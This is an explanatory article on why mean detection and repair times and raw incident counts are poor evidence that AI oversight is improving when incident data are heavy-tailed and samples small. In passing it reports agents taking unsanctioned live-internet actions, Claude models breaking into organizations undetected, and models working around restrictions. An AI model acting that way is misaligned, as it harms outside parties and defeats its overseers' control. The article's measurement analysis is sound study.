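# Measuring whether an AI safety program works when incident data are heavy-tailed

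## What incident statistics are meant to show

Organizations that build or run AI systems record incidents in which those systems misbehave. The standard statistics from these records are the number of incidents, their severity, and how long people took to notice and fix them. Managers and regulators treat these statistics as evidence about AI oversight, meaning the people, monitoring tools and procedures that notice and correct harmful or unauthorized behavior by AI systems. Oversight is one part of a safety program, which is an organization's whole effort to prevent, notice and learn from failures. Averaging repair times is a practice older than software. Dark Reading's *Why mean time to repair no longer serves* traces it to manufacturing, where physical parts wore out in fairly regular ways and average repair times were reasonably consistent.

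Suppose a company uses AI agents to write code and manage customer accounts, and its oversight team logs 25 incidents a quarter. The average time between the start of an incident and its detection fell from 40 hours last quarter to 20 this quarter, and the head of the team has to tell the board whether oversight improved. It may have, but the average could also have halved because last quarter had one very slow case and this quarter had none, because the team changed how it decides when an incident began, or because monitoring got worse and now misses the incidents that take longest to find.

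### What goes into the log

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. An agent causes an incident if it sends a customer's records to a stranger, or if it logs in to a server it has no permission to use, even if the login has no consequences. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. For example, an agent issues a command to delete a live database, but a filter blocks it.

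Others define these terms differently. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, "AI hazards". If the team adopted these definitions, it would probably stop counting the harmless login as an incident, and its incident count would fall with no change in what the agents do.

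The team also has to decide what counts as one incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* treats these as a single incident because the actions clustered into a few connected behaviors. The AI developer Anthropic faced a similar choice that month, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups six runs into three incidents. Four of those runs hit the same organization. Both groupings are sensible, but a team that counted each run as an incident would have recorded 10 incidents for AISI and 6 for Anthropic.

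Severity is how bad an incident was. For an ordinary online service, the grades can be fairly plain. In the visual guide to *Incident Metrics* from GitLab, which hosts software projects, the top level means that the service is unavailable or completely unusable, and the next means that it is highly degraded with no workaround. Misbehavior by an AI system has no such obvious scale. Perset and Aranda call an incident serious when it involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but they add that the assessment depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. The organization that had the incident often grades it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions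 on paid data. Anthropic rates these cases as "significantly less severe" than its earlier break-ins. Although Anthropic was grading its own record, the rating may well be right, since it found minimal real-world impact.

Duration is a poor stand-in for severity, at least in software. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), a talk based on a public collection of outage reports, found essentially no correlation between the two in about 7,000 incidents. One 116-hour entry was a log update that nobody was worried about. AI incidents could differ, because an agent with stolen credentials can presumably do more damage the longer it keeps them.

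### Where the clocks start and stop

Time to detect runs from the start of an incident until someone notices it. Time to resolve runs from the same start until the incident is over. Their averages are the mean time to detect (MTTD) and the mean time to resolve (MTTR), though the R can also stand for repair or recovery. Here is one invented incident from the team's log, in which an agent copies customer data to an outside server:

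| Moment | Time | Who supplies the time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent first acts out of bounds | Monday 09:00 | An investigator, afterwards, from the agent's logs |
| A customer first feels an effect | Monday 13:00 | The customer, or service data |
| Someone at the company notices | Tuesday 09:00 | An automatic alert, or a person's memory |
| An engineer starts work | Tuesday 09:20 | The engineer |
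| The agent loses its access | Tuesday 10:00 | The engineer |
| The last cleanup ends | Friday 17:00 | Whoever closes the case |

The time to detect is 24 hours if measured from the first forbidden act and 20 hours if measured from the first effect on a customer. The time to resolve is 25 hours if the incident ends when the agent loses its access and 104 hours if it ends with the cleanup. Nash describes duration as "fuzzy on both ends", and people with a stake in the answer often decide when an incident starts and ends.

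Published definitions differ on these points. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* says that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, starts timing an outage when a customer could first see the impact, even if monitoring missed it. Azure then splits the outage into time to detect, time to engage the right engineer and time to fix, which add up to the time to mitigate. This method works when customers notice outages, but it works less well for AI incidents whose victims notice nothing. For example, Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations that Claude models broke into, and neither had detected the intrusion.

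GitLab also measures from the start of customer impact, but if nobody recorded that, it uses the time when staff declared the incident. If an incident went unnoticed for a month, the measured duration would then leave out that month. What GitLab calls MTTR is also a median over a rolling 30 days, so two companies can publish figures called MTTR that measure different things. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts from discovery instead. According to the text that CounselStack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so one that took seven months to notice an incident and then reported it in two weeks would meet the deadline.

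One hour and three days are both fair descriptions of how long the AISI incident lasted. The agents' activity ran from July 25 to July 28, 2026. A security alert went off on the morning of the 28th, and staff ended every run within an hour of it. Only the three-day figure includes the time in which oversight was failing.

### What a recorded count is made of

The number of incidents in a log is the product of four things:

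recorded count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share noticed × share reported

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. A carmaker might measure it in miles driven, and the team measures it in agent runs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same split, but combines noticing and reporting into one factor. Epidemiologists have good reason to separate the two. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes infected people who never seek care from patients who do but are missing from the official statistics. In its worked example, 1,000 cases are reported to health authorities. If 55% of patients who sought care were reported, about 1,800 sought it. If 60% of people with symptoms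 sought care, about 3,000 had symptoms. If 90% of infections cause symptoms, there were about 3,300 infections. For the team, an infected person who never seeks care corresponds to an incident that nobody notices, and a patient missing from the statistics corresponds to an incident that an engineer fixes without logging.

Suppose the team's log shows 50 incidents instead of the usual 25. The table starts from an invented baseline and gives four ways the count could have risen to 50.

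| | Agent runs | Incidents per 1,000 runs | True incidents | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 20% | 50% | 25 |
| Better detection, safer agents | 100,000 | 2.0 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Twice the use | 200,000 | 2.5 | 500 | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| Fuller reporting | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 20% | 100% | 50 |
| More dangerous agents | 100,000 | 5.0 | 500 | 20% | 50% | 50 |

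In the second row, the true incident rate fell by a fifth and the team noticed 2.5 times as large a share of incidents, so the count doubled. That is about as good a quarter as an oversight team could hope for. The count also doubled in the last row, but that quarter was a disaster.

Medicine has many cases in which the recorded frequency of a condition changed because detection changed, not because risk did. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) calls this surveillance bias. Recorded prostate cancer in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after a new blood test came into use, without a matching change in deaths. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of research on blood clots in patients with head injuries, found clots in 5.5% of patients where doctors tested only on suspicion,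 15.1% where they scanned everyone on day seven, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. The two higher figures come from one group of patients each, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the patients, but more scanning would be expected to find more clots.

Dividing by exposure removes one of the four factors, and it can reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans came to them for support. Such responses rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the conversations in which they could have occurred rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate extrapolates from one company, OpenAI, to the whole market, and the researchers calculate only a 58.6% probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell.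 Even so, users of public AI incident databases often have no exposure figure to work with.

The team is better off because it can count its own agent runs, but it lacks the third factor, the share of incidents that somebody notices. That share is very nearly what the board is asking about, and the team can't calculate it from the log, which contains only the incidents that somebody noticed.

### One slow case among ten

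Detection times make for awkward averages. In the nearly 10,000 outage reports behind Nash's talk, most durations were short and a few were enormous. Data like these are heavy-tailed: rare, very large values account for much of the total. Take ten detection times from the team's log for last quarter, in hours:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 365

The last value comes from an agent that used someone else's password for 15 days before anyone checked. The ten values add up to 400 hours, so the mean is 40 hours, although nine of the ten incidents were found within 10 hours. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 3.5 hours.

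If the team halves all nine of the ordinary times, the median drops by half, but the mean drops only from 40 hours to about 38, a 4% change too small for a board to notice. If the only change is that someone stumbles on the borrowed password after 165 hours, the median stays the same and the mean falls to 20 hours, so one lucky discovery is enough to produce the team's good news.

The median summarizes everyday performance better than the mean, but it doesn't change when the slowest case gets much worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a break-in by a Claude model in January 2026 that the company found only in August, a delay of roughly 5,000 hours. If that delay replaced the one of 365 hours, the mean would jump to about 500 hours, while the median would still be 3.5. A team that watched only the median would see no sign of the case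 it most needed to know about. The mean can also mislead, because an incident has no detection time until someone finds it. The January break-in could not raise any average until August, when looking harder uncovered it.

### What would make a measure useful

A measure of oversight is useful if it changes when oversight changes, stays the same when oversight does, and is hard to improve by any other means. Safety engineers set similar requirements long ago. In *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, Bellamy and Sol (2012) list 30 criteria for the indicators that chemical plants and their regulators use. For example, an indicator should capture enough events to show a trend, clearly separate good performance from bad, and resist manipulation. They also acknowledge that research had not yet found significant quantitative links between such indicators and major accidents, so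 the criteria rest more on good sense than on testing.

MTTD is easy to manipulate, even without cheating. If the team starts logging trivial violations that a filter catches at once, and 25 of them join last quarter's 25 incidents, the mean falls from 40 hours to 20. Starting the clock at the alert or never searching old records would also lower it. Reiman and Pietikainen (2010), in *Indicators of safety culture*, a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, warn that staff can become more interested in managing an indicator than in the thing it indicates. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck similarly say that average recovery times and raw incident counts create perverse incentives at software companies.

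Some measures are more reliable. Azure's engineers noticed that detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did, so they began to track the share of outages that monitoring detected. GitLab tracks a similar share, and counts an incident as internally detected only if an alert had fired by the time staff opened the incident. This stops anyone from attaching an alert afterwards to improve the figure. For the team, a share like this would be closer to what the board wants to know than an average of hours, though it still leaves out every incident that went undetected by both monitoring and people.

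The remaining requirement is that a measure stay stable when nothing has changed, which depends partly on sample size. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on keeping online services running, Davidovič used simulations to show that averages such as MTTR are poorly suited to judging trends in production incidents. With 25 incidents a quarter and a tail like the one above, quarterly averages of 40 hours and 20 hours could easily occur without any change in oversight.

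## Statistical theory: how many incidents a comparison needs

A fall in detection time from 40 hours to 20, on 25 incidents a quarter, is weaker evidence when detection times vary widely from one incident to the next. The more they vary, the more incidents it takes to tell a real change from luck, and a standard formula gives the number.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose each period contains n independent incidents, and detection times have the same variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean) in both periods. The average detection time in each period then has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n, because the variances add. The square root of 2σ²/n is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

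Analysts usually call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would land above the threshold half the time and below it the other half. For the comparison to succeed 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. That 80% is the statistical power, the chance that a comparison reveals a change of a given size when the change is real. The smallest change that the team can reliably detect is therefore

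difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × variance / n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

Here n is the number of incidents in each period, so the whole comparison needs 2n incidents. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many.

A comparison can need many incidents even when the data are not heavy-tailed. If detection times followed a bell curve with a mean of 40 hours and a standard deviation of 20, a 10% fall would be 4 hours, and n would be 2 × 2.8² × 400 / 16, or 392. The team would need almost four years of incidents before the change and almost four years after it.

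### Lognormal detection times

The logarithms of detection times might follow a bell curve, although the times themselves do not. The times would then have a lognormal distribution. *Lognormals and friends* (Dodds, 2024), a set of lecture slides, shows how this distribution can arise when many random factors multiply a quantity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and sums of many random terms tend toward a bell curve. Detection could plausibly work this way. For example, a missing log might triple the search time, and a holiday weekend might double it again.

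Two numbers describe a lognormal distribution: μ, the mean of the logarithms, and σ, their standard deviation. Dodds gives the median as e^μ and the mean as e^(μ + σ²/2), so a larger σ pulls the mean further above the median. If σ is 1.5 and the mean is 40 hours, the median is 13 hours. About 77% of incidents then take less time than the mean, and the slowest tenth account for 59% of the total hours. A σ of 1.5 is not extreme for the team, because the logarithms of last quarter's ten sample times, which ran from 1 hour to 365, have a standard deviation of 1.7.

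The variance of a lognormal distribution is (e^(σ²) − 1) × mean², which comes to 8.49 × mean² when σ is 1.5. A 10% fall is 0.1 × mean. The mean cancels out, and the formula gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × 8.49 / 0.1² ≈ 13,300

At 25 incidents a quarter, that is 133 years of data for each period. (If every time falls by 10%, the variance shrinks a little too, which brings the number down to about 12,000.)

The team needs fewer incidents if it compares the average logarithms of the detection times. The logarithms have a variance of only 1.5², or 2.25. A 10% fall in every detection time lowers every logarithm by 0.105, because ln 0.9 = −0.105. Detecting that fall takes an n of about 3,200. A halving lowers every logarithm by 0.693, which reduces n to about 74. The table gives n for falls of several sizes.

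| Fall in every detection time | Incidents per period, comparing means | Incidents per period, comparing logarithms | Time to collect the smaller number, at 25 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,300 | 3,200 | 32 years |
| 25% | 2,100 | 430 | 4 years |
| 50% | 530 | 74 | 9 months |
| 75% | 240 | 19 | Under 3 months |

The team would therefore usually miss changes of ordinary size. Comparing one quarter with another using logarithms, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 70% or more. It would detect a true halving 37% of the time and a true 10% improvement 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms when nothing has changed.

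The board's figures look even less reliable, because they are plain averages. If the true mean is 40 hours and σ is 1.5, the difference between two quarterly averages has a standard error of 33 hours. The 20-hour fall that the team wants to report could easily be due to chance.

These numbers depend heavily on σ. The ten sample times have a mean of 40 hours and a median of 3.5, and a lognormal distribution with that mean and median would have a σ of 2.2. Detecting a 10% fall in its mean would take about 200,000 incidents per period, or about 6,800 if the comparison used the logarithms of the times.

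Some large companies do have enough incidents for such comparisons. *DrP* (2025) describes a tool that automates outage investigations at Meta, and compares average resolution times, counted from detection, with and without the tool across thousands of incidents over a full year. *Diviner* (2026), on an AI agent with a similar job, also uses several thousand incidents. The median time from detection to mitigation was about a third as long when engineers used the agent. In a separate comparison of teams that adopted it, times were about 52% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 58%. An interval that narrow makes chance an unlikely explanation, but *Diviner* acknowledges that the incidents or the staffing may also have differed.

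### Power laws

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, though both can be very large, while a power law may have neither. In a power law, the share of incidents that last longer than x hours falls in proportion to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

When a = 1, doubling the duration halves the share of incidents that last at least that long. Incidents of 20 to 40 hours are half as common as incidents of 10 to 20 hours, but they last twice as long, so both groups contribute the same number of hours to the total. The group from 40 to 80 hours contributes the same amount, as does every group after it, and the groups never end, so the mean is infinite. The same is true for any a below 1. Variance depends on squared durations, which quadruple when a duration doubles, so by the same reasoning the variance is infinite whenever a is 2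 or less.

If the true mean is infinite, a sample's average is still finite, but it does not converge as the sample grows, and it tends to jump upward whenever a new record case arrives. If a is between 1 and 2, the average does converge, but slowly. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/a)), where n is the number of observations. For a = 1.14, halving the error takes about 280 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for bell-curve data.

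An exponent of 1.14 corresponds roughly to the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated that a sample from such a distribution needs more than a billion additional observations before its average is as stable as that of a bell-curve sample. The calculation assumes independent observations from a single unchanging distribution with a finite mean. It measures error by the average absolute distance between the sample mean and the true mean, which still works when the variance is infinite.

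Software engineers cite that figure, but it appears to be too high. It comes from an approximate formula. Solving Taleb's definition directly, with the rate of shrinkage above, gives on the order of a million observations to match 30 from a bell curve. The approximate formula also gives 543 observations for an exponent of 3, while the direct solution gives about 60. Even with the corrected figure of a million, a team with 100 incidents a year would need about 10,000 years to collect that many.

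In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR*, software engineer Lorin Hochstein simulated incident durations from a heavy-tailed power law with a true mean of 15 minutes and plotted the average of 25 incidents for each month. The average was below 5 minutes in the first two months and rose to about 12 in the third. It then fell steadily until the eighth month, held level, and rose sharply in the twelfth. These movements were all due to chance, since every incident came from the same distribution, but a manager could easily find an explanation for each. When Hochstein used a thin-tailed distribution with the same mean, the monthly averages stayed close to 15.

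The simulation uses a very heavy tail, with an exponent of about 1.04, so the mean is only just finite. Roughly six in ten of the simulated incidents last exactly one minute, and the average depends on a few very long ones that most months don't contain. Hochstein believes that real incident durations follow a power law, but says the simulated data are not evidence of it. Davidovič's simulations, which start from real outage records, are a better guide to what software companies face.

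Tails this heavy occur in practice. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) studied electricity outages at five American utilities, measuring each event by the minutes of power lost per customer. The tail exponents ranged from 0.71 to 1.44, and three of the five were below 1, where a power law with no upper limit has no finite mean.

Real outages have a maximum size, and detection times have a maximum length, since no incident can go unnoticed for longer than the system has existed. A limit makes the mean and variance finite, but it doesn't help much. Ahmad and Dobson capped the largest possible blackout at one month without power for every customer, then worked out how many large events a utility needs before the standard error of a yearly index is 10% of its value. They needed 200 events for an index built on logarithms, and between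 800 and about 420,000 for the same index without logarithms, depending on the utility and the curve they fitted. In a companion paper, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026), they measured events by the number of failed lines instead. About two years of one utility's records were enough with logarithms, compared with almost 12 years without them.

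### Which distribution is it?

The team might hope to learn whether its detection times follow a lognormal distribution or a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) describe a test for this in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Power laws usually hold only for large values, so an analyst first estimates where the tail starts and how steeply it falls. The analyst chooses the starting point above which the fitted curve matches the data most closely.

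Next, the analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measures how far each one is from the power law that fits it best. If at most 10% of them are further from their best fit than the real data are from theirs, the analyst rejects the power law. Otherwise the power law remains possible, but other distributions may fit just as well. The analyst therefore compares how probable the data are under the power law and under each rival, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

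Clauset and colleagues warn against the usual shortcut of plotting the data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line, because samples of 100 from a lognormal, a power law and an exponential distribution can all look roughly straight. Their own test could not reject the power law for any of the three at that size. In a deliberately difficult trial, they needed about 1,000 observations in the tail alone to find reliably where the tail began.

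They also tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. The power law passed their test in 17, but they could rule out the lognormal in only one of the 24. The data on American blackouts, for example, covered 211 events, with 59 in the tail, and were compatible with both distributions. The oversight team would need ten years to log 1,000 incidents, and most of those would not be in the tail.

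Whether incident severity follows a lognormal or a power law hardly matters for comparing one quarter with the next, but it matters a great deal for predicting the worst case. As Taleb points out, a lognormal behaves like a bell curve when σ is small and much like a power law when σ is large. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*, from Probably Overthinking It, Allen Downey fitted a lognormal to the energy of about 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California. The curve looks good for most of them, but it implies that about 30 per million reach magnitude 4, when the true figure is about 1,800. A team that fitted a lognormal to its ordinary incidents and used it to estimate the chance of a year-long undetected intrusion could be wrong by a similar factor.

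### Skew, infinite variance and small samples

Critics of MTTR often run together three problems that have different remedies.

A skewed distribution has a long tail on one side, so its mean doesn't describe a typical incident. If the variance is finite, a company with enough incidents can still estimate that mean well.

Infinite variance is worse, because the sample-size formula then gives no finite number and more data makes the average only slightly more stable. The team would have to use a different statistic, such as the median or the average logarithm.

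A small sample makes changes hard to detect whatever the distribution. The bell-curve example above had no skew or heavy tail, and detecting a 10% fall still took 392 incidents per period. Choosing a better statistic cannot fully make up for having only 25 incidents.

Surfing Complexity concludes from the power law that trends in MTTR carry no useful information. This is about right for a team with 25 incidents a quarter, even if incident durations are lognormal with σ = 1.5 instead. It would be wrong for a company with many thousands of incidents whose durations are lognormal.

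### Replacing the mean

Statisticians have several substitutes for the mean that one extreme case can't dominate. The table shows their values for last quarter's ten detection times (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 365 hours) and for the three altered versions of that quarter from earlier.

| Hours | Last quarter | Nine ordinary cases twice as fast | Worst case found after 165 hours | Worst case found after 5,000 hours |
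|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 38 | 20 | 504 |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 90th percentile (ninth of the ten) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Trimmed mean (without fastest and slowest) | 4.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

All four substitutes show the improvement in ordinary detection, which barely changes the mean. The lucky discovery that cut the mean in half has little effect on them. But when the worst case goes from two weeks to seven months, only the geometric mean changes, and it changes little.

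The median is the easiest to explain to a board, but it wastes some information. If times are lognormal with σ = 1.5, detecting a halving takes about 115 incidents per period with medians and 74 with logarithms. Higher percentiles are further into the tail and need more data. Detecting the same halving takes about 215 incidents per period at the 90th percentile and more than 1,000 at the 99th.

Companies that run AI services already use percentiles. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) tracks the 50th and 75th percentiles because they are more useful in daily operations than extreme outliers. The 75th percentile of the time to mitigate an incident rose from about 32 hours in April 2025 to 49 in May, which the study links to manual repairs. If those times were lognormal with σ = 1.5, each month would need about 180 incidents for a rise of that size to be statistically significant,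 so a service with fewer incidents could not rule out chance.

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back into hours. It makes the best use of lognormal data and takes every case into account, but it treats equal ratios as equally important. If one detection time falls from an hour to six minutes and another grows from 500 hours to 5,000, the geometric mean stays the same. Few people responsible for AI oversight would accept that trade, since an agent can do far more in an extra 4,500 hours than in an extra 54 minutes.

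A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the fastest and slowest cases. This can be reasonable for time to resolve, where the slowest cases may matter little. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that low-severity incidents took by far the longest to mitigate, because engineers left them open. Trimming is much harder to defend for time to detect, because it would discard the slowest case in the team's log, the borrowed password, which is the kind of failure that oversight exists to prevent.

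Rank tests use only the order of the incident durations, not their values in hours. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, pairs every incident in one quarter with every incident in the other and counts how often the first took longer. If nothing has changed, that should happen in about half the pairs. For lognormal data, the test is almost as efficient as comparing logarithms and needs about 77 incidents per period to detect a halving. It doesn't assume that the data are lognormal.

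When the team's nine ordinary cases speed up, last quarter's incidents are slower in 68 of the 100 pairs, counting ties as half. With only ten incidents on each side, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. If instead the worst case stays hidden for 5,000 hours, the count only moves from 50 pairs to 49.5, because it reflects which incident in each pair was slower, not by how much.

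No single number here covers both ordinary performance and the worst failures. The team would do better to report a median or geometric mean for ordinary performance and list the slowest cases individually, remembering that the slowest may not have been found yet. It could also count the incidents that took longer than a set limit, such as a week. One extreme delay can't dominate that count, but incidents that exceed the limit are rare.

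### Comparing rare counts

Suppose ten incidents exceeded the limit one year and five the next. If nothing changed and the agents did the same amount of work in both years, each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The chance that five or fewer would fall in the second year is 15%, and the chance that five or fewer would fall in the first is the same. A split at least this uneven would therefore happen about 30% of the time with no change (p ≈ 0.30).

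This test is somewhat cautious. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, developed an alternative that detects real differences more often while rarely exceeding its stated rate of false alarms. A better test helps slightly, but 15 incidents are still too few to give strong evidence of a halving. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the team would need to expect about 46 incidents in the first year. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% fall, it would need to expect about 1,500.

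Exposure can change the result. If the agents did twice as much work in the second year and the incident rate per unit of work stayed the same, each incident had a two-thirds chance of falling in that year, and a split of ten to five would be quite surprising (p below 0.02). Very small counts can also be informative when the difference is large. Fay (2026) gives an example in the documentation for the statistical software package *exactci*, with 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure and 10 in 20,000. The second rate is more than four times the first, and p is 0.042.

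All these calculations assume that incidents happen independently. AI incidents often don't, because copies of one model can repeat the same mistake many times in a week. If the team counted every run in an episode like AISI's as a separate incident, one bad week could look like a significant trend.

A year with no incidents is the hardest to interpret. If each agent run independently has a probability p of causing a recorded incident, the chance of none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the team logs no incidents in 100,000 runs, the rate of recorded incidents could still be as high as 3 per 100,000.

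Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule gives an upper limit on a side effect's frequency rather than an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. A small trial produces a high limit even when the drug is harmless.

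For AI oversight, underestimating the incident rate is the more serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the amount of observation. If a tenth of the team's incidents reach the log, the limit on the true rate is 30 per 100,000 runs, ten times the limit calculated from the log. If monitoring can't detect a certain kind of incident, a count of zero puts no limit on its rate, however many runs the agents complete.

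## Simulations and records from software outages

A simulation can reuse the incident durations that a company recorded, so it doesn't need the assumption about how durations vary that a sample-size formula requires. Davidovič, a reliability engineer at Google, ran such simulations in 2021, and much of the later criticism of MTTR in software builds on them.

### Shortening half the incidents

Davidovič used Google's own incidents and the public records of three unnamed companies, which he called A, B and C. He asked whether the improvement would show up in MTTR if a company bought a product that made every incident 10% shorter.

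In a Monte Carlo simulation, Davidovič split a company's incidents at random into two equal groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and subtracted one group's average duration from the other's. He repeated this many times with new random splits and counted how often the shortened group had the shorter average. Every run contained a real improvement because he had shortened the incidents himself.

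The oversight team's ten detection times (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 365 hours) show how the comparison can still fail. In any split into two groups of five, the group with the 365-hour case has the higher average. That is the group with the improvement in half of all splits, so a real 10% improvement looks like a worsening half the time. A 90% improvement would look like a worsening just as often, because the longest case would still take 36.5 hours, which is more than any five of the other times combined.

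Real outage records are less extreme than this but have the same problem. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gives the size of each company's record, and *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes the results.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the full record | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
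| Runs in which the average rose despite the improvement | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which the average fell by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

Davidovič was willing to accept random flukes in 10% of runs, and all three companies were well above that.

If the differences between groups followed a bell curve, the percentages also show roughly how large the improvement was compared with chance. Shortening every incident by 10% took about 15 minutes off the average at Companies A and B, where the typical chance difference between two groups was about 45 minutes and an hour, respectively. At C, the improvement was about 26 minutes and the typical chance difference about 30. The second-to-last row of the table is more damaging to the average as a measure than the last row. The last row looks worse than it is for A and B, because when the true improvement is 15 minutes, even a good measure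 will show at least 15 minutes only about half the time.

Davidovič also ran the comparison without shortening any incidents. Surfing Complexity quotes his conclusion that many of these runs would have convinced an observer that MTTR had become much shorter or much longer. With chance differences as large as Company A's, two groups that differ only by luck would have averages more than 15 minutes apart about three quarters of the time.

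The oversight team is in a weaker position than any of the three companies. If its detection times are lognormal with σ = 1.5 and it compares 25 incidents from one quarter with 25 from the next, a true 10% improvement would look like a worsening more than 40% of the time.

### Medians, counts and totals

Nash warns that switching from the mean to the median doesn't make the comparison reliable, and that is about right for a 10% change at these sample sizes. If Company A's durations in 2019 were lognormal, the median would have moved the wrong way in about 34% of runs, compared with 38% for the mean. The median helps more when the tail is heavier or the improvement is larger.

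Counting incidents avoids the problem of long durations, but when incidents are rare, the count can stay the same or rise even if a control works. Benninghoff simulated a very large firm that suffers a data breach about once every three years. The firm adopts a security control that cuts the rate by 25%, then compares the five years before with the five years after. The number of breaches fell in 48% of runs, stayed the same in 24% and rose in 29%. The firm would have needed 250 years of data before the change and 250 years after it for the count to fall in 96% of runs.

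The oversight team logs far more incidents than that firm has breaches. If the true rate of recorded incidents fell by 25%, the next quarter's count would be lower about 80% of the time, and a full year's count about 97% of the time. In this respect, a count is much steadier than an average duration. But it also falls when the team notices fewer incidents.

Total duration is the count multiplied by the average, so it varies with both. If incidents arrive independently and their durations vary as much as Company A's, the total is about a tenth noisier than the average. The total still has an advantage over the average, because preventing an incident can never increase the total. The *Incident metrics pulse guide*, from the software company incident.io, describes a month with fewer incidents and less total downtime than the month before, but in which MTTR rose from 20 minutes to 25 because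 one unusual incident pulled the average up.

Prevention alone can have the same effect. Suppose the oversight team fixes the causes of the five incidents it found fastest, so they don't recur. The total drops from 400 hours to 391, but the average rises from 40 hours to 78 because only the slow cases remain. Teams often learn to prevent easy problems first, so a rising average may accompany a good safety program.

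Long incidents also account for more of the harm than their number suggests. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains why customers and engineers can disagree about how long outages last. Engineers count each outage once, but a ten-hour outage catches far more customers than a ten-minute one. In Brooker's example, half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in 100 lasts more than ten hours. If the durations are lognormal, the average outage lasts just over an hour, but the average customer who runs into an outage has run into one that lasts about six hours. (By Brooker's formula, that customer has about three hours left to wait.)

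Brooker therefore dislikes trimmed means, which discard the part of the data that dominates customers' experience. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that does some damage every hour it goes unnoticed.

Davidovič recommended measuring less at once. The Chief I/O's *How to Analyze Incidents Better with the Right Metrics* quotes his point that if a company improves one step of its response, measuring the other steps too makes the effect harder to see. Suppose a team cuts the average time to hand an alert to an engineer from 30 minutes to 15. If handover times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the sample-size formula gives about 28 incidents per period. If the team instead measures the whole time to resolve, with a standard deviation of five hours, it needs about 6,300 per period to detect the same 15-minute improvement.

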